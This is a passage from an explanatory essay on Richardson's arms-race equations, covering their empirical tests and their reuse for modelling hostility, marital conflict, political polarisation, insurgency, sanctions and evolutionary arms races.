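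An average over many countries can hide large differences between them, but Dunne and colleagues found no systematic pattern when they split the sample by income. In an earlier review, *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), Dunne and Smith concluded that the coefficients are unlikely to stay constant over time and that two countries can't be studied apart from their wider strategic setting. They added that lopsided contests, such as those between governments and armed groups, may matter more than the symmetric races that are easiest to estimate.

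### The United States and China

Recent work on the United States and China has measured the scale of their rivalry better than how each country reacts to the other. In *Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China*, Kavanagh (2026) estimated how much American military spending goes towards competing with China. Her estimate, as reported in The Brown Daily Herald's *U.S. spent roughly $3.4 trillion in military competition with China* (2026), averages about $260 billion a year from 2012 to 2024. This figure classifies spending by purpose and doesn't give a reaction coefficient, since the United States might have spent part of the money on ships and aircraft even if China had armed more slowly.

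*Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (2026) compares China and the United States over 1989–2018 and finds that China's military spending largely followed its economic growth, while American spending depended more on strategy and politics than on growth. The Chinese result fits a domestic explanation, because a government that spends a steady share of a fast-growing economy on its military will raise military spending quickly even if it is not reacting to a rival. But the study relates each country's spending to its own economy, so it does not show whether either country would have spent a different share without the other.

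*A fuzzy systems approach to modeling the US-China arms race* (2024) combines Richardson's differential equations with fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp categories such as "threatened" with degrees. This may describe officials' judgements more realistically, but it also requires the modeller to make more choices. Analysts already disagree about how to count Chinese military spending outside the official budget and how to adjust for lower Chinese prices.

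A two-country model may include too few countries. Vision of Humanity's *Rising military spending in a fragmenting world* describes several overlapping regional rivalries rather than a single arms race. American spending fell in 2025, which led allies to speed up their own buildups. In Richardson's terms, the allies have a negative coefficient on American arms, as free-riders do. These changes partly cancel in NATO's total spending, so an analyst who looked only at the total might miss them.

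### Arming from within

The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas drew a more radical conclusion from the weak results. Smith reports that Senghaas thought research on the origins of particular weapons had made the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". In his view, internal pressures drive national armaments policy, and the enemy serves mainly to justify it, so each country's arsenal would grow in much the same way even if the other country's did not. For example, a laboratory improves last decade's missile, a manufacturer needs orders to keep its factory open, and an air force wants a successor to its present bomber.

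This idea was slow to enter formal models. *Arms Races* (1980), a note subtitled "External Security or Domestic Pressure?", observed that Richardson's model and several well-known modifications of it all assumed a process of action and reaction. One could express Senghaas's view in Richardson's equations by setting k and l to zero and making a and b negative, so that a large military establishment contributes to its own growth. The two sides' combined spending would then follow the same pattern as in a runaway race, which is also the pattern in the figures for 1909–13.

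The history of those years gives Senghaas only limited support. Stevenson finds that new technology contributed little to the land race, that equipment probably took less than a quarter of army budgets, and that business lobbies were too weak to force up orders on their own. Domestic politics had a large effect, but mostly slowed the buildup. French governments shortened military service after the Dreyfus affair, and Hungarian politicians blocked a larger army for years. Only foreign crises overcame this resistance. Senghaas's argument is more convincing for the Cold War, when a weapon could take ten years to develop and its designers had to guess what the enemy would have by then.

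Smith observes that economists tend to treat Richardson's equations like supply and demand curves, as a way to organise questions rather than as an exact law. On this view, it doesn't matter much that no constant k fits a century of budgets. An analyst can still use the equations to ask how each side responds to the other, what restrains it and what it would do alone. This is a reasonable use of a model, but supply and demand are easier to separate than the two sides of an arms race. Economists can often find an event that shifts supply and leaves demand alone, such as a frost that ruins a coffee crop, and so observe each curve separately. Such events are rare in arms races, but Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 was one. It weakened the Russian army for reasons unrelated to Germany, and for several years it also weakened the case for larger forces in Berlin and Vienna. A few cases like this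 are better evidence that states react to each other than a long period in which both sides' military spending rises.

### Does a runaway end in war?

Richardson took a runaway arms race to mean war. Professor Piaggio objected that it might have seemed "more natural to have taken it as bankruptcy". Richardson answered that no state was known to have gone bankrupt through an arms race. He added that threats strain diplomacy so much that people may feel relieved when war breaks out. This psychological claim doesn't give a level of arms beyond which war should be expected.

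In *Arms and Insecurity*, Richardson reported that historians mention an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He suspected that they had missed some races because few of them examined budgets. Even so, most wars evidently begin without an arms race. To judge how dangerous races are, we would also need to count the races that ended peacefully and the disputes that involved no race.

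The political scientist Michael Wallace made such a comparison in 1979. He took 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked whether the two sides had been arming rapidly beforehand. He found a surprisingly strong link between rapid arming and war, which attracted wide attention during the debate over nuclear disarmament. In 1983 Paul Diehl repeated the test with different rules and found a much weaker link.

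| | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, became wars | Disputes without an arms race | Of these, became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Two decisions account for much of the difference. Wallace multiplied the two sides' growth rates together, so a surge in one side's spending could count as an arms race even if the other side's was barely growing. Diehl required both sides' spending to grow by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate war. The outbreak of war in the summer of 1914 therefore counted as several cases supporting his theory, although the decisions for war that summer were hardly independent of one another.

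Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997). She used the measures of arming proposed by Diehl and by another critic, Michael Horn, and found a positive and significant link between arming and escalation with every measure and set of disputes she tried. Removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. Her results make it hard to dismiss Wallace's finding as a product of bad counting, though his 82 per cent is certainly too high. Her later work suggests that nuclear weapons weaken the link.

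Such a correlation doesn't show that the arms cause the war. Governments that expect to fight will arm first, and the same quarrel may cause both the buildup and the war. Diehl and two colleagues later took long-standing rivalries into account and found that an arms race raised the risk mainly between countries that had already clashed many times. All these studies also begin with a dispute, so they leave out any effect of arming on whether a dispute arises. If a buildup deterred the other side from starting a dispute, the sample would not include it.

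None of these studies tested exactly what Richardson proposed, either. He distinguished the speed of an arms race from its acceleration. He thought a race was dangerous when the yearly increases in spending were themselves growing, as in a runaway, but that the two sides might be approaching a balance if the increases were shrinking. Wallace and Diehl both measured speed, so a pair whose spending grows by 10, 9 and then 8 per cent counts as racing under their rules, although Richardson might have expected that race to calm down.

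Stevenson's comparison of three European arms races suggests another source of danger. France and Prussia raced from 1866 to 1870 and went to war. The powers raced again from 1887 to 1893 but reached a fairly stable balance at a higher level without fighting. In both 1870 and 1914, one side believed that its advantage was about to pass to the other. The German General Staff thought its army strong in 1914 and expected France and Russia to overtake it by about 1917. Stevenson considers the race before 1914 a necessary but not sufficient condition for the war. If he is right, the danger comes less from the total, which Richardson plotted, than from an expected reversal of the gap between the two sides. The symmetric equations rule out such a reversal, because in them the gap falls or rises smoothly to a fixed value.

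Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, covered far more countries than earlier studies. They tested whether a rise in military spending made later conflict more or less likely, using data on 161 countries over 75 years. They found no significant change in the first two or three years. Ten years after a 12 per cent increase in spending, conflict was 2 per cent less likely than average. This is a fall of roughly half a percentage point, since countries were in conflict in about 26 per cent of all years. The decline was mainly in civil wars. Democracies that spent more had less conflict later, while autocracies had slightly more.

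Benmelech and Monteiro argue that the true effect of military spending must be at least as peaceful as the estimate, because governments arm when they expect trouble, which should make arms look more dangerous than they are. This argument is persuasive for effects over a year or two. Over ten years, arms could instead look safer than they are, because a country with a growing economy and a capable state may both spend more on its army and suffer fewer rebellions.

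Their results for pairs of countries are the closest to Richardson's subject. An 11 per cent rise in two countries' joint spending was associated with a 5.3 per cent fall in the chance of conflict between them ten years later. But they found this fall only when they counted indirect conflicts, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. They found no significant effect on direct conflict, and the sample of pairs contains just 61 conflicts. Joint spending is also a poor measure of an arms race, because it can rise by the same amount whether both countries arm or only one does.

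de Coning and Sandvik (2025), in *Preparing for the wrong war?*, read the evidence differently and warn that sustained buildups statistically raise the risk of war, depending on the circumstances. The two findings can both be true. An ordinary budget increase in an ordinary year may do no harm, while a long mutual buildup between two old enemies makes their next quarrel more likely to end in fighting.

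## Reuse for hostility between people and groups

Richardson's equations can describe any two parties that can provoke each other to escalate, because nothing in them is specific to weapons. Researchers have used them, or equations of the same form, to model hostility between nations, casualties in a war and arguments between spouses.

### What a transfer requires

Smith points out that Richardson did not specify who the actors are, what motivates them or whether the process takes months or centuries. Anyone who applies the equations to a new conflict has to settle these points. They must identify the parties, each of which must act as a unit, and choose a level that can be measured separately for each party. Each of the three terms also needs a mechanism: a party must be able to notice the other's level, something must wear down its own level, and it must have a reason to raise that level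 even if the other party did nothing. Finally, the coefficients need a time scale. A fatigue coefficient of 0.5 per year is only 0.0014 per day, which is too small to detect in a month of daily records.

Beckmann and colleagues suggest coverage of a political scandal as a suitable case. The parties are two competing news outlets, and the level is the share of pages or airtime each devotes to the story. Each outlet gives the scandal more room when its competitor does. The share cannot exceed 100%, so runaway escalation ends with both outlets covering little else.

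The mechanisms matter because the same equation can tell different stories. Suppose two neighbours quarrel over noise, and the level is the number of complaints each sends to the landlord per month. The landlord's records fit this rule for both:

x(next month) = 0.5x + 0.3y + 2

Each neighbour settles at ten complaints a month. The fatigue coefficient is 0.5, since half of last month's complaints drop out, and all three of the interpretations that Smith lists for arms budgets are possible here:

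- **Exhaustion.** Writing complaints is tiring, and the more a neighbour has written, the more he cuts back.
- **Slow adjustment.** Each neighbour wants to send four complaints plus 0.6 for every one he provokes from next door, and each month he moves halfway to that number.
- **Inertia.** Half of each month's complaints simply repeat old ones out of habit, and the rest are new.

Suppose the landlord introduces an online form that makes complaining effortless. If the coefficient measures exhaustion, it falls, and once it is below 0.3, complaints grow without limit. If the coefficient measures the speed of adjustment, the neighbours reach ten complaints sooner and stop there. If it measures habit, the form changes nothing unless it also makes old complaints easier to repeat. The landlord's records from before the change fit all three interpretations equally well, so he can't use them to predict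 what the form will do.

### Hostility and the image of hostility

The economist Kenneth Boulding restated Richardson's model in *National Images and International Systems* (1959), replacing arms with hostility. In his version, the rate at which one nation's hostility changes depends on the other nation's level of hostility. He developed the idea in his 1962 book *Conflict and Defense*. According to Beckmann and colleagues, each party's hostility in the later version tends to return to a base level, and the other party's hostility drives it up.

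Hostility has an advantage over weapons as a variable, because a negative value simply means friendship, whereas a negative value for weapons requires the awkward step of subtracting exports from defence budgets. But a government has to infer its rival's hostility, while it can count its rival's ships. Boulding therefore argued that a nation reacts to its image of the other's hostility, which may be wrong. He thought that most nations believe their enemies are more hostile to them than they are to their enemies, which cannot be true of both sides in a quarrel.

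The effect of such a mistake depends on its form, but Boulding did not work out how. Suppose two nations have the coefficients of the mild pair from earlier sections (reaction 0.3 and fatigue 0.5 per year) and a grievance of 10 points of hostility per year.

| How each side sees the other's hostility | Where each side's own hostility settles |
|---|---|
| Accurately | 50 |
| 10 points too high | 65 |
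| At one and a half times its true level | 200 |
| At twice its true level | Never settles |

A fixed error acts as extra grievance, so it raises the equilibrium but can't cause a runaway. A proportional error multiplies the reaction coefficient. If each side in this pair exaggerates the other's hostility by more than two-thirds, a stable rivalry becomes a runaway, even though neither side's temperament has changed. Better information about the other side could then stop the escalation without settling any dispute.

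Boulding doubted that such images change easily. He thought people acquire them in childhood, mostly from their families, and that a country's leaders usually share the popular image instead of inventing it. Yet he observed that within fifteen or twenty years Americans had come to see Germany and Japan as valuable allies instead of enemies, and the Soviet Union as a great enemy instead of an ally. Constant grievances don't explain such reversals, so an analyst would have to change the constants partway through or add more countries to the model.

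Boulding described the feelings among many nations in a grid, with a separate number from −5 (very hostile) to 5 (very friendly) for each nation's attitude to each of the others. He proposed filling it in either by scoring each year of a pair's history for war, threat, treaty or alliance and taking the average, or by analysing official messages, speeches, newspaper editorials and cartoons.

Only the second method can test Richardson's equations. As Boulding noted, the historical method always gives two nations the same score for each other. This makes x and y equal, so A's equation reduces to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g, and no amount of data can separate reaction (k) from fatigue (a). Richardson's plot of four countries' combined budgets had the same defect. Speeches and editorials give each side its own series, although a government may sound angrier than it is to please voters or frighten its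 rival.

### Bateson's schismogenesis

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson was working on a similar idea before he met Richardson's equations (*Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, 1972). In the 1930s he studied the Iatmul people of New Guinea and noticed sequences in which A's acts provoked B's acts, which provoked stronger acts from A. He called this schismogenesis. It is symmetrical when both parties do the same kind of thing, as when two men boast at each other, and complementary when they do different things that fit together, as when one man's bullying makes another more submissive, which encourages more bullying.

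In an essay first published in 1949, Bateson explains that he tried in 1939 to state the theory in terms of Richardson's equations. For symmetrical schismogenesis he chose the equations for rivalry, in which the stimulus to A is the amount by which B is ahead:

dx/dt = K(y − x)

dy/dt = K(x − y)

He thought that boasting, if anyone could measure it, might follow a rule of this kind. But when each side responds only to the gap between them, their rivalry can't escalate without limit, which is why Richardson had set this version aside. If one man boasts at a level of 10 and the other at 20, they meet at 15 and stay there. Richardson's main equations fit Bateson's verbal description better, because in them more boasting by B always prompts more from A.

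For complementary schismogenesis, Bateson rejected Richardson's equations for submission, because in them a side gives way only gradually. He wanted the sign to change sharply, and he got this by turning the rivalry term round, so that A is stimulated by being ahead:

dx/dt = C(x − y)

dy/dt = C(y − x)

This version does run away. With C at 0.3 per week, two people who start at 16 and 14 are at about 35 and −5 after five weeks. Their total stays at 30 while the gap grows at 60 per cent a week. The negative level can naturally be read as one person submitting while the other dominates, and a tiny initial difference determines who dominates.

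Bateson had observed that a little symmetrical rivalry relieves the strain of a very unequal relationship, and he was tempted to explain this by the opposite signs of the two terms. If a pair's behaviour contains both, they combine into (C − K)(x − y). With C at 0.3 and K at 0.2, the gap grows by 20 per cent a week, compared with 60 per cent without the rivalry. If K is larger than C, the gap closes. A weekly game of chess between an overbearing manager and a timid clerk might work this way. However, the algebra works only if beating someone at chess and giving him orders can be measured on the same scale, and Bateson had no measurements of either.

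Bateson also disagreed with Richardson about what stops an escalation. In Richardson's equations, fatigue grows in proportion to hostility. Bateson thought that human contests more often build to a climax that releases the tension, and that the wish for this release draws people into fights they would otherwise have the sense to avoid. This can be added to the equations by resetting hostility to zero whenever it reaches a set limit. If two sides each have a reaction coefficient of 0.6, a fatigue coefficient of 0.5 and a grievance of 10, their hostility grows forever in Richardson's own equations. With a limit of 100, they instead have an outburst about every seven years.

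Bateson, who worked in Bali with Margaret Mead from 1936, found no schismogenic sequences among adults there and traced this to their upbringing. A Balinese mother would tease her child into excitement and then let her attention wander just before the climax, so the child learned to distrust such exchanges. Adults also handled quarrels formally. Two men who had fallen out would register the quarrel with the Rajah's local representative and agree that whichever spoke to the other first would pay a fine or make an offering.

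This procedure held the quarrel at its existing level and, Bateson stresses, did not try to make the men friends. In Richardson's terms, it left the grievances unchanged and set both reaction coefficients close to zero. Two people with the mild pair's coefficients, who had settled at 50 each, would then drift down to 20, the level their grievances alone would produce.

If nations differ only in their constants, as Richardson supposed, Bali has very low reaction coefficients, and in Bateson's account childhood training can set them. The evidence comes from observations by two anthropologists, who took no measurements and had no comparison group. Bateson mentions one exception, the Balinese kingdom of Karangasem, which conquered the neighbouring island of Lombok in the eighteenth century.

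### Fights, and the war in Vietnam

Boulding referred readers to Anatol Rapoport's long review, *Lewis F. Richardson's mathematical theory of war* (1957), for an account of Richardson's theory. Rapoport thought that others had already developed Richardson's philosophy, psychology and methods, and that Richardson was original in how far he went in combining them. Rapoport's *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) placed the equations in a wider scheme of three kinds of conflict. In a fight, each blow provokes the next and nobody plans ahead. In a game the opponents calculate, and in a debate they try to change each other's minds. Rapoport put the arms race chapters in a part called "The Blindness of the Mass", separate from the part on strategy.

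Under this scheme, the more people react without thinking, the better the equations should work. Lowe and Alcock (1969) tested a similar idea in *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*. They proposed that an escalating limited war is less calculated and more irrational than an old-fashioned declared war, so Richardson's equations would describe the fighting in Vietnam. They used total casualties in place of total arms spending and looked for the straight line that Richardson had found in the budgets of 1909–13.

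They found one, with a single sharp change of slope. Apart from this break, the escalation looked much like the arms race before the Second World War. Lowe and Alcock took this as confirmation that the equations fit the war, but they did not confirm their broader idea that limited wars are less calculated. They suggested two possible causes for the break, the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964 and the attack on the American base at Pleiku in February 1965, which the United States answered at once by bombing North Vietnam.

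The straight line is weak evidence that the two sides were reacting to each other. Like Richardson's total of four budgets, total casualties can grow exponentially for several reasons (observational equivalence), including one side's decision to send more troops every few months. Casualties also don't measure each side's level separately, as the model requires. A single battle kills people on both sides, so their losses rise together even if neither side reacts to the other. The change of slope probably came from a decision in Washington, which the equations can represent only as a new set of constants.

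Lowe and Alcock noticed that the break came around a change of president and speculated that the next change, in January 1969, might bring another. They also suggested that negotiations and a reduction in the fighting were more likely after a significant withdrawal of American combat troops. American deaths peaked in 1968 and fell in each of the next four years, as President Nixon withdrew troops. But formal talks had opened in Paris in May 1968, before any withdrawal. The forecast of another break was a good guess about American politics, but it relied little on the equations, which have no term for a change of president.

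In 1977, P. Terrence Hopmann and Theresa Smith applied the model to Soviet and American behaviour in the test ban talks of 1962–63, which led to a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In talks, friendly behaviour can also reinforce itself, with each concession prompting another until the two sides agree. The main difficulty with this case is that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments in the middle of the period. If both then became more accommodating, their behaviour would move together whether or not either was responding to the other's offers.

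### Ethiopia and Eritrea, day by day

Beckmann and colleagues had much more detailed data for the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, which lasted from May 1998 to May 2000. They chose this war because they thought outsiders had played no decisive part, which leaves just two parties. Their data came from GDELT, a large database of coded events. Each act by one country towards the other has a Goldstein score, between −10 and 10, for its effect on relations. They used the day's total as the rate of escalation and the running sum since 1995 as the level of hostility.

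They then tested which series improve a forecast of a country's acts on a given day when the forecast already uses that country's own recent acts. They ran the test in both directions and got the same results for both countries.

| Does this help to forecast a country's daily acts? | Before the war | During the war | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's daily acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rival's accumulated hostility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
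| The country's own accumulated hostility | No | No | No |

The second row supports the reaction term, in which the rival's level affects a side's rate of change. The support is limited because this kind of test shows only that one series helps predict another, not whether the response was hostile. The third row is evidence against fatigue. If a country's hostility tends to return to a base level, de-escalation should follow a high level, but Beckmann and colleagues found no sign of this. All their variants of the model include a return to a base level, even the one in which each side reacts to the other's rate of escalation, so they concluded that the data contradict the whole family of models.

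Their second objection was that smooth equations with constant coefficients don't generate offensives that start when the roads dry out. Three peaks dominate the scores during the war: the Eritrean attack on Badme in May 1998 and the air war that followed, Ethiopia's offensive of February 1999, and its final attack in May 2000. Between offensives, the rainy season kept motorised troops from moving. During the war, each country's acts were also correlated mainly with its own acts of the previous week, which suggests planned operations.

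The second objection is stronger. Fatigue's failure in the test depends heavily on how Beckmann and colleagues measured hostility. They used a running sum in which an act of war counts forever and only friendly acts lower the total. An exhausted army stops attacking but doesn't start making friendly gestures, so its daily score falls to around zero and its total stays at the peak. The test would therefore detect reconciliation but not exhaustion.

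Fatigue could also act too slowly to show up in two years of daily scores. At a rate of 0.5 per year, an accumulated level of 10,000 points would lower a country's score by 14 points a day, which is hard to see if a single offensive can move the score by hundreds.

The result changes if the level is the intensity of fighting on a given day. Beckmann and colleagues found that the daily scores were stationary in all three periods, meaning they kept returning to a stable average. Richardson's fatigue term predicts this for a stable pair, and each country's daily acts also helped to forecast the other's. The same records are therefore evidence against the fatigue term if hostility is a stock that builds up, but are compatible with it if hostility is a daily intensity. Beckmann and colleagues recognised that Goldstein scores might be a poor measure, but thought it more likely that the model was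 wrong, since other researchers had used the scores successfully. They also accepted that their criticism might not apply to arms races, where the level is a stock of weapons that wears out and costs money to keep.

### Couples

Researchers avoid several of these problems when they study arguments between spouses, because they can record the whole exchange and score each person separately. The psychologist John Gottman and the mathematical biologist James Murray, with several colleagues, published a model of such arguments in *The Mathematics of Marital Conflict* (1995). Each couple spent fifteen minutes discussing a subject they disagreed about. Observers scored each speaking turn by subtracting negative behaviour from positive, so a high score here means warmth.

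With x for the wife's score and y for the husband's, the model for the wife is:

x(next turn) = rx + I(y) + c

The constant r is the wife's emotional inertia, the share of her present mood that she carries into her next turn. The constant c is what she brings to the conversation regardless of what her husband does, and the function I(y) is his influence on her. If I(y) is ky, this is the yearly version of Richardson's equation, with c as the grievance and 1 − r as the fatigue coefficient. A wife whose husband had no influence on her would settle at c/(1 − r), just as a country with no rival settles at g/a. The resemblance is in the form, which is common in models from biology, Murray's own field.

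Gottman and Murray did not assume that influence is proportional. In one version, a partner's negative remarks have a stronger effect than positive ones. Suppose that for both spouses r is 0.5 and c is 0.1, and that I(y) is 0.3y when y is positive but 0.6y when it is negative. Half of each spouse's mood then fades every turn, which is enough to contain the response to positive remarks but not to negative ones. The outcome therefore depends on how the conversation begins. If both spouses start at the same score, their scores settle at 0.5 when they start above −1 but fall further every turn when they start below it.

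The marriage model's main advance on the arms race studies is its method of estimating the constants. The model assumes that the husband has no influence on his wife in turns where his score is zero, so those turns can be used to estimate her inertia and her constant. Subtracting both from her scores in all the other turns leaves his influence. Two hostile powers provide no such baseline, because neither ever has a military budget of zero.

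Couples at lower risk of separating tended to have a more positive starting point, and in later work on newlyweds the estimated constants helped to predict divorce. The researchers treated the constants as lasting traits of a couple and related them statistically to what happened later. This statistical step was needed because the equations work in turns of speech, so running them forward predicts the rest of the conversation, not the next four years.

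Such predictions also need testing on new couples. In 2001 Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep warned that formulas for predicting divorce look far more accurate on the couples used to build them than on others. A model that estimates several constants per spouse from one short conversation is especially prone to this problem.

### Political parties

Political polarisation seems to fit Richardson's equations, with each party moving further from the centre because the other has. Naomi Leonard and colleagues tested a broader model in *The Nonlinear Feedback Dynamics of Asymmetric Political Polarization* (2021), using the positions of Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress. In this model, the level is a party's ideological position, and resistance to extreme positions corresponds to fatigue. Shifts in public opinion push the parties one way or the other, like a grievance that varies over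 time.

Leonard and colleagues found that the main force could come from inside each party. A party that has moved away from the centre may move further because of its own earlier move, for example if its moderates retire and more radical candidates replace them. In a simplified linear form, with s for the strength of this self-reinforcement, the equation is:

dx/dt = (s − a)x + g

The equation does not include the rival's position. If s is less than a, the party stays near a position set by public opinion, and if s is greater, it drifts away faster and faster. Leonard and colleagues concluded that the Republicans had probably passed this threshold and that the Democrats were approaching it. They attributed the difference to how public opinion had swung left and right over the years.

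This applies Senghaas's explanation of the arms race to politicians, and it has the same practical consequence. If each party is driven by internal causes, its opponent's move back towards the centre would not slow it down. Only changes within the party, such as different rules for choosing candidates, would do that. In a Richardson process, by contrast, a party would move back towards the centre when its opponent did.

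## Reuse for insurgency, evolution and software agents

In Richardson's equations, each side's strength only provokes the other, but in a war that strength also destroys the other side's forces. *When Lanchester met Richardson, the outcome was stalemate* (MacKay, 2015) combines both effects in one model of insurgency, in which an army kills rebels but also drives people to join them.

### Lanchester's square law

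The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the classic equations for destruction in 1914, and Mikhail Osipov proposed them independently in Russia a year later. Suppose x and y are the numbers of soldiers on the two sides, and every soldier can aim at a particular enemy. Each side then loses soldiers in proportion to the number firing at it:

dx/dt = −py

dy/dt = −qx

Here p is the rate at which each of B's soldiers puts A's soldiers out of action, and q is the rate for each of A's. These are Richardson's equations with negative reaction coefficients and no fatigue or grievance. MacKay (2006), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates, which gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

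qx² − py² = constant

A wins if the constant is positive. Because the numbers are squared, a larger force has a disproportionate advantage. 100 soldiers beat 60 equally skilled enemies and have 80 left. If another 60 enemies then arrive, the 80 beat them too and have 53 left. But if all 120 enemies had fought together, they would have beaten the 100 and had 66 left.

Smith contrasts two traditions that began with similar pairs of equations. Operational researchers who followed Lanchester use mathematics to win wars, while peace researchers who followed Richardson use it to stop them.

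### A state against rebels

Adding Lanchester's losses to Richardson's equations gives:

dx/dt = (k − p)y − ax + g

dy/dt = (l − q)x − by + h

If both sides recruit in response to each other faster than they kill each other, the conflict follows Richardson's model with smaller reaction coefficients. The two armies either level off or keep growing while they fight.

For an insurgency, x is the state's forces and y is the rebels. The state sends in reinforcements faster than the rebels kill its soldiers (k > p), and it kills rebels faster than it provokes people to join them (q > l). The rebellion survives only because of its grievance, h, which brings in recruits whatever the state does.

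Suppose the state would keep 40,000 soldiers if there were no rebels (a = 0.5 and g = 20, counting in thousands and years). For each rebel, it adds one more soldier per year than it loses (k − p = 1). The rebels gain 6,000 recruits a year from grievance and lose a fifth of their number each year to fatigue. Each soldier removes 0.3 rebels per year and provokes 0.2 people to join, a net removal of 0.1. An army of 40,000 removes a net 4,000 rebels a year, fewer than the 6,000 who join, so the war settles into a stalemate with 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 rebels.

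If the army provokes half as many people but kills at the same rate, its net removal rises to 8,000 a year, and the state wins from any starting point. Otherwise, it wins only if it starts with a large advantage. An army of 110,000 facing 5,000 rebels eliminates them in about 17 months. An army of 90,000 reduces them to about 1,200, but the army shrinks as the threat recedes, and the rebellion recovers to 5,000.

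The army of 110,000 wins only if the war is treated as over once no rebels are left. If the grievance remains, the rebellion starts again in the equations when the army falls below 60,000, which in this example happens a little over a year later. A state that wins by provoking less avoids this, because its usual 40,000 soldiers are enough to keep the rebellion at zero. The rebels can't win in either case, since the state always recruits more soldiers when its army is small.

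### Guerrillas

Lanchester's equations assume that both sides can see their targets. In 1962 Seymour Deitchman changed this for guerrilla war, in which the rebels can see the soldiers but the soldiers fire into areas where rebels may be hiding. The rebels' losses then depend on the number of soldiers firing and on the number of rebels there to be hit. With Richardson's terms added, the rebels' equation becomes:

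dy/dt = lx − qxy − by + h

The state's equation stays the same. The rebels' equation can be written as (l − qy)x + (h − by), which shows why neither side can now grow without limit. If y is greater than both l/q and h/b, both brackets are negative and the rebellion shrinks. In a large rebellion, each additional soldier still provokes the same number of recruits but hits more rebels. The number of rebels is therefore limited, and so is the army, because it responds to the rebels and has fatigue of its own.

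The same asymmetry keeps a small rebellion from being wiped out. When few rebels are left, the army hits almost none of them but provokes as many people as before, so the rebellion grows again and the result is always a stalemate. In the earlier example, setting q to 0.06 gives the same 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 rebels. The table shows what the state can achieve from there.

| Change | Soldiers | Rebels |
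|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| The state doubles the army it would keep without rebels | 88,600 | 4,300 |
| The army provokes half as many people | 47,100 | 3,500 |
| Grievance brings in half as many recruits | 48,200 | 4,100 |

Doubling the basic army achieves less than either of the other changes, and no army, however large, can push the rebellion below 3,300. MacKay concludes that a state can't defeat an insurgency by force alone and must change the underlying parameters.

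One such change is better intelligence, which lets soldiers aim at individual rebels. The state can then eliminate the rebellion if aimed fire removes more people than the army provokes. In the example, the state is certain to win if each soldier removes more than 0.35 rebels a year with aimed fire, in addition to those hit by unaimed fire. A later paper, *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, examines how armies provoke people in more detail, using more complex functions for collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians.

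### The check against 42 insurgencies

Rebels hide their numbers, which makes these equations hard to estimate directly. But the model also predicts how the size of the army a state needs depends on the losses it suffers, and both are easier to observe.

In Deitchman's equations without Richardson's terms, qx² − 2py stays constant, as MacKay sets out, where x is the size of the army and y is the number of rebels. The smallest army that can win therefore grows with the square root of the number of rebels. The army's losses, py, are proportional to the number of rebels, so the army needed should also grow with the square root of its losses, an exponent of 0.5. If one insurgency inflicts four times the losses of another, defeating it should take an army twice as large. Lanchester's original equations give an exponent of 1, which means an army four times as large.

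*A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* (Goode, 2010) used a US Army database with yearly figures for more than 100 conflicts. Across 42 insurgencies, the required army size was proportional to losses raised to the power 0.45, so four times the losses required an army about 1.9 times as large. This exponent is close to Deitchman's prediction and far from Lanchester's.

The result supports Deitchman's account of how losses grow, but it doesn't test Richardson's contribution to the model, because the prediction of 0.5 leaves out provocation, fatigue and grievance. Without those terms, Deitchman's equations predict that one side wipes out the other, whereas the combined model predicts a stalemate. The exponent also comes from comparing different wars, so it may reflect other differences between them. Goode found that force requirements also depend on population size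 and the share of troops drawn from the host country.

He warns that having enough troops is necessary for success but far from sufficient. France won militarily in Algeria, where the forces under its command peaked at nearly 60 per 1,000 residents, but still conceded independence. A model that counts only soldiers and rebels would show a French victory.

The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical data on combat, found no correlation between the number of troops per resident and the outcome of insurgencies, but the number of troops per insurgent did matter. Governments facing broadly popular insurgencies lost every time they had five or fewer troops per insurgent, and won three-quarters of the time when they had ten or more. Governments send more troops to harder wars, which can hide the benefit of sending them, so the lack of a correlation with troops per resident doesn't refute Goode's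 result.

### Sanctions and counter-sanctions

Fradkov (2022), in *Dynamics and Stability under Iterated Sanctions and Counter-sanctions*, also started from Lanchester's equations but arrived at a model closer to Richardson's. Sanctions provoke counter-sanctions instead of destroying them, so he made the effect of each side on the other positive. In each round, a side responds to its rival's latest increase:

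x(next round) = x + α(y − y(previous round))

y(next round) = y + β(x − x(previous round))

If A raises its sanctions by 10 points, B responds with 10β and A then adds 10αβ. The increases die out if αβ is less than 1. The same condition applies to two powers that respond to the growth of each other's arms instead of their level. If α and β are both 0.8, A's sanctions end up about 28 points above their starting level and B's about 22. They stay there because the model has no fatigue term to bring them down.

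Fradkov describes a diplomatic tradition of "mirror response", in which a government answers each package of sanctions with one at least as strong. If both governments do this, αβ is at least 1 and the sanctions never level off. He concludes that stability requires coordination between countries. But in the basic version of his model, either side can end the escalation alone by responding weakly enough. Random variation in the responses makes the condition for stability stricter. He doesn't estimate α or β for any real dispute.

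### Foxes and rabbits

The biologists Dawkins and Krebs described a process much like Richardson's in their 1979 paper *Arms races between and within species*. An adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, can change the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, and so produce a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result may be "an unstable runaway escalation".

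Smith points out that Dawkins and Krebs don't cite Richardson or write down any equations, but are much more specific than he was. They specify the parties, the time scale and the mechanism, as anyone who applies Richardson's equations to a new subject has to do. The parties are lineages, so a single fox chasing a single rabbit is not an arms race in their sense. The time scale is evolutionary, and they compare the process to submarine designers learning from earlier failures, not to one submarine hunting one ship. The mechanism is natural selection. Slow rabbits leave fewer offspring when foxes are fast, and as rabbits become faster, slow foxes go hungry.

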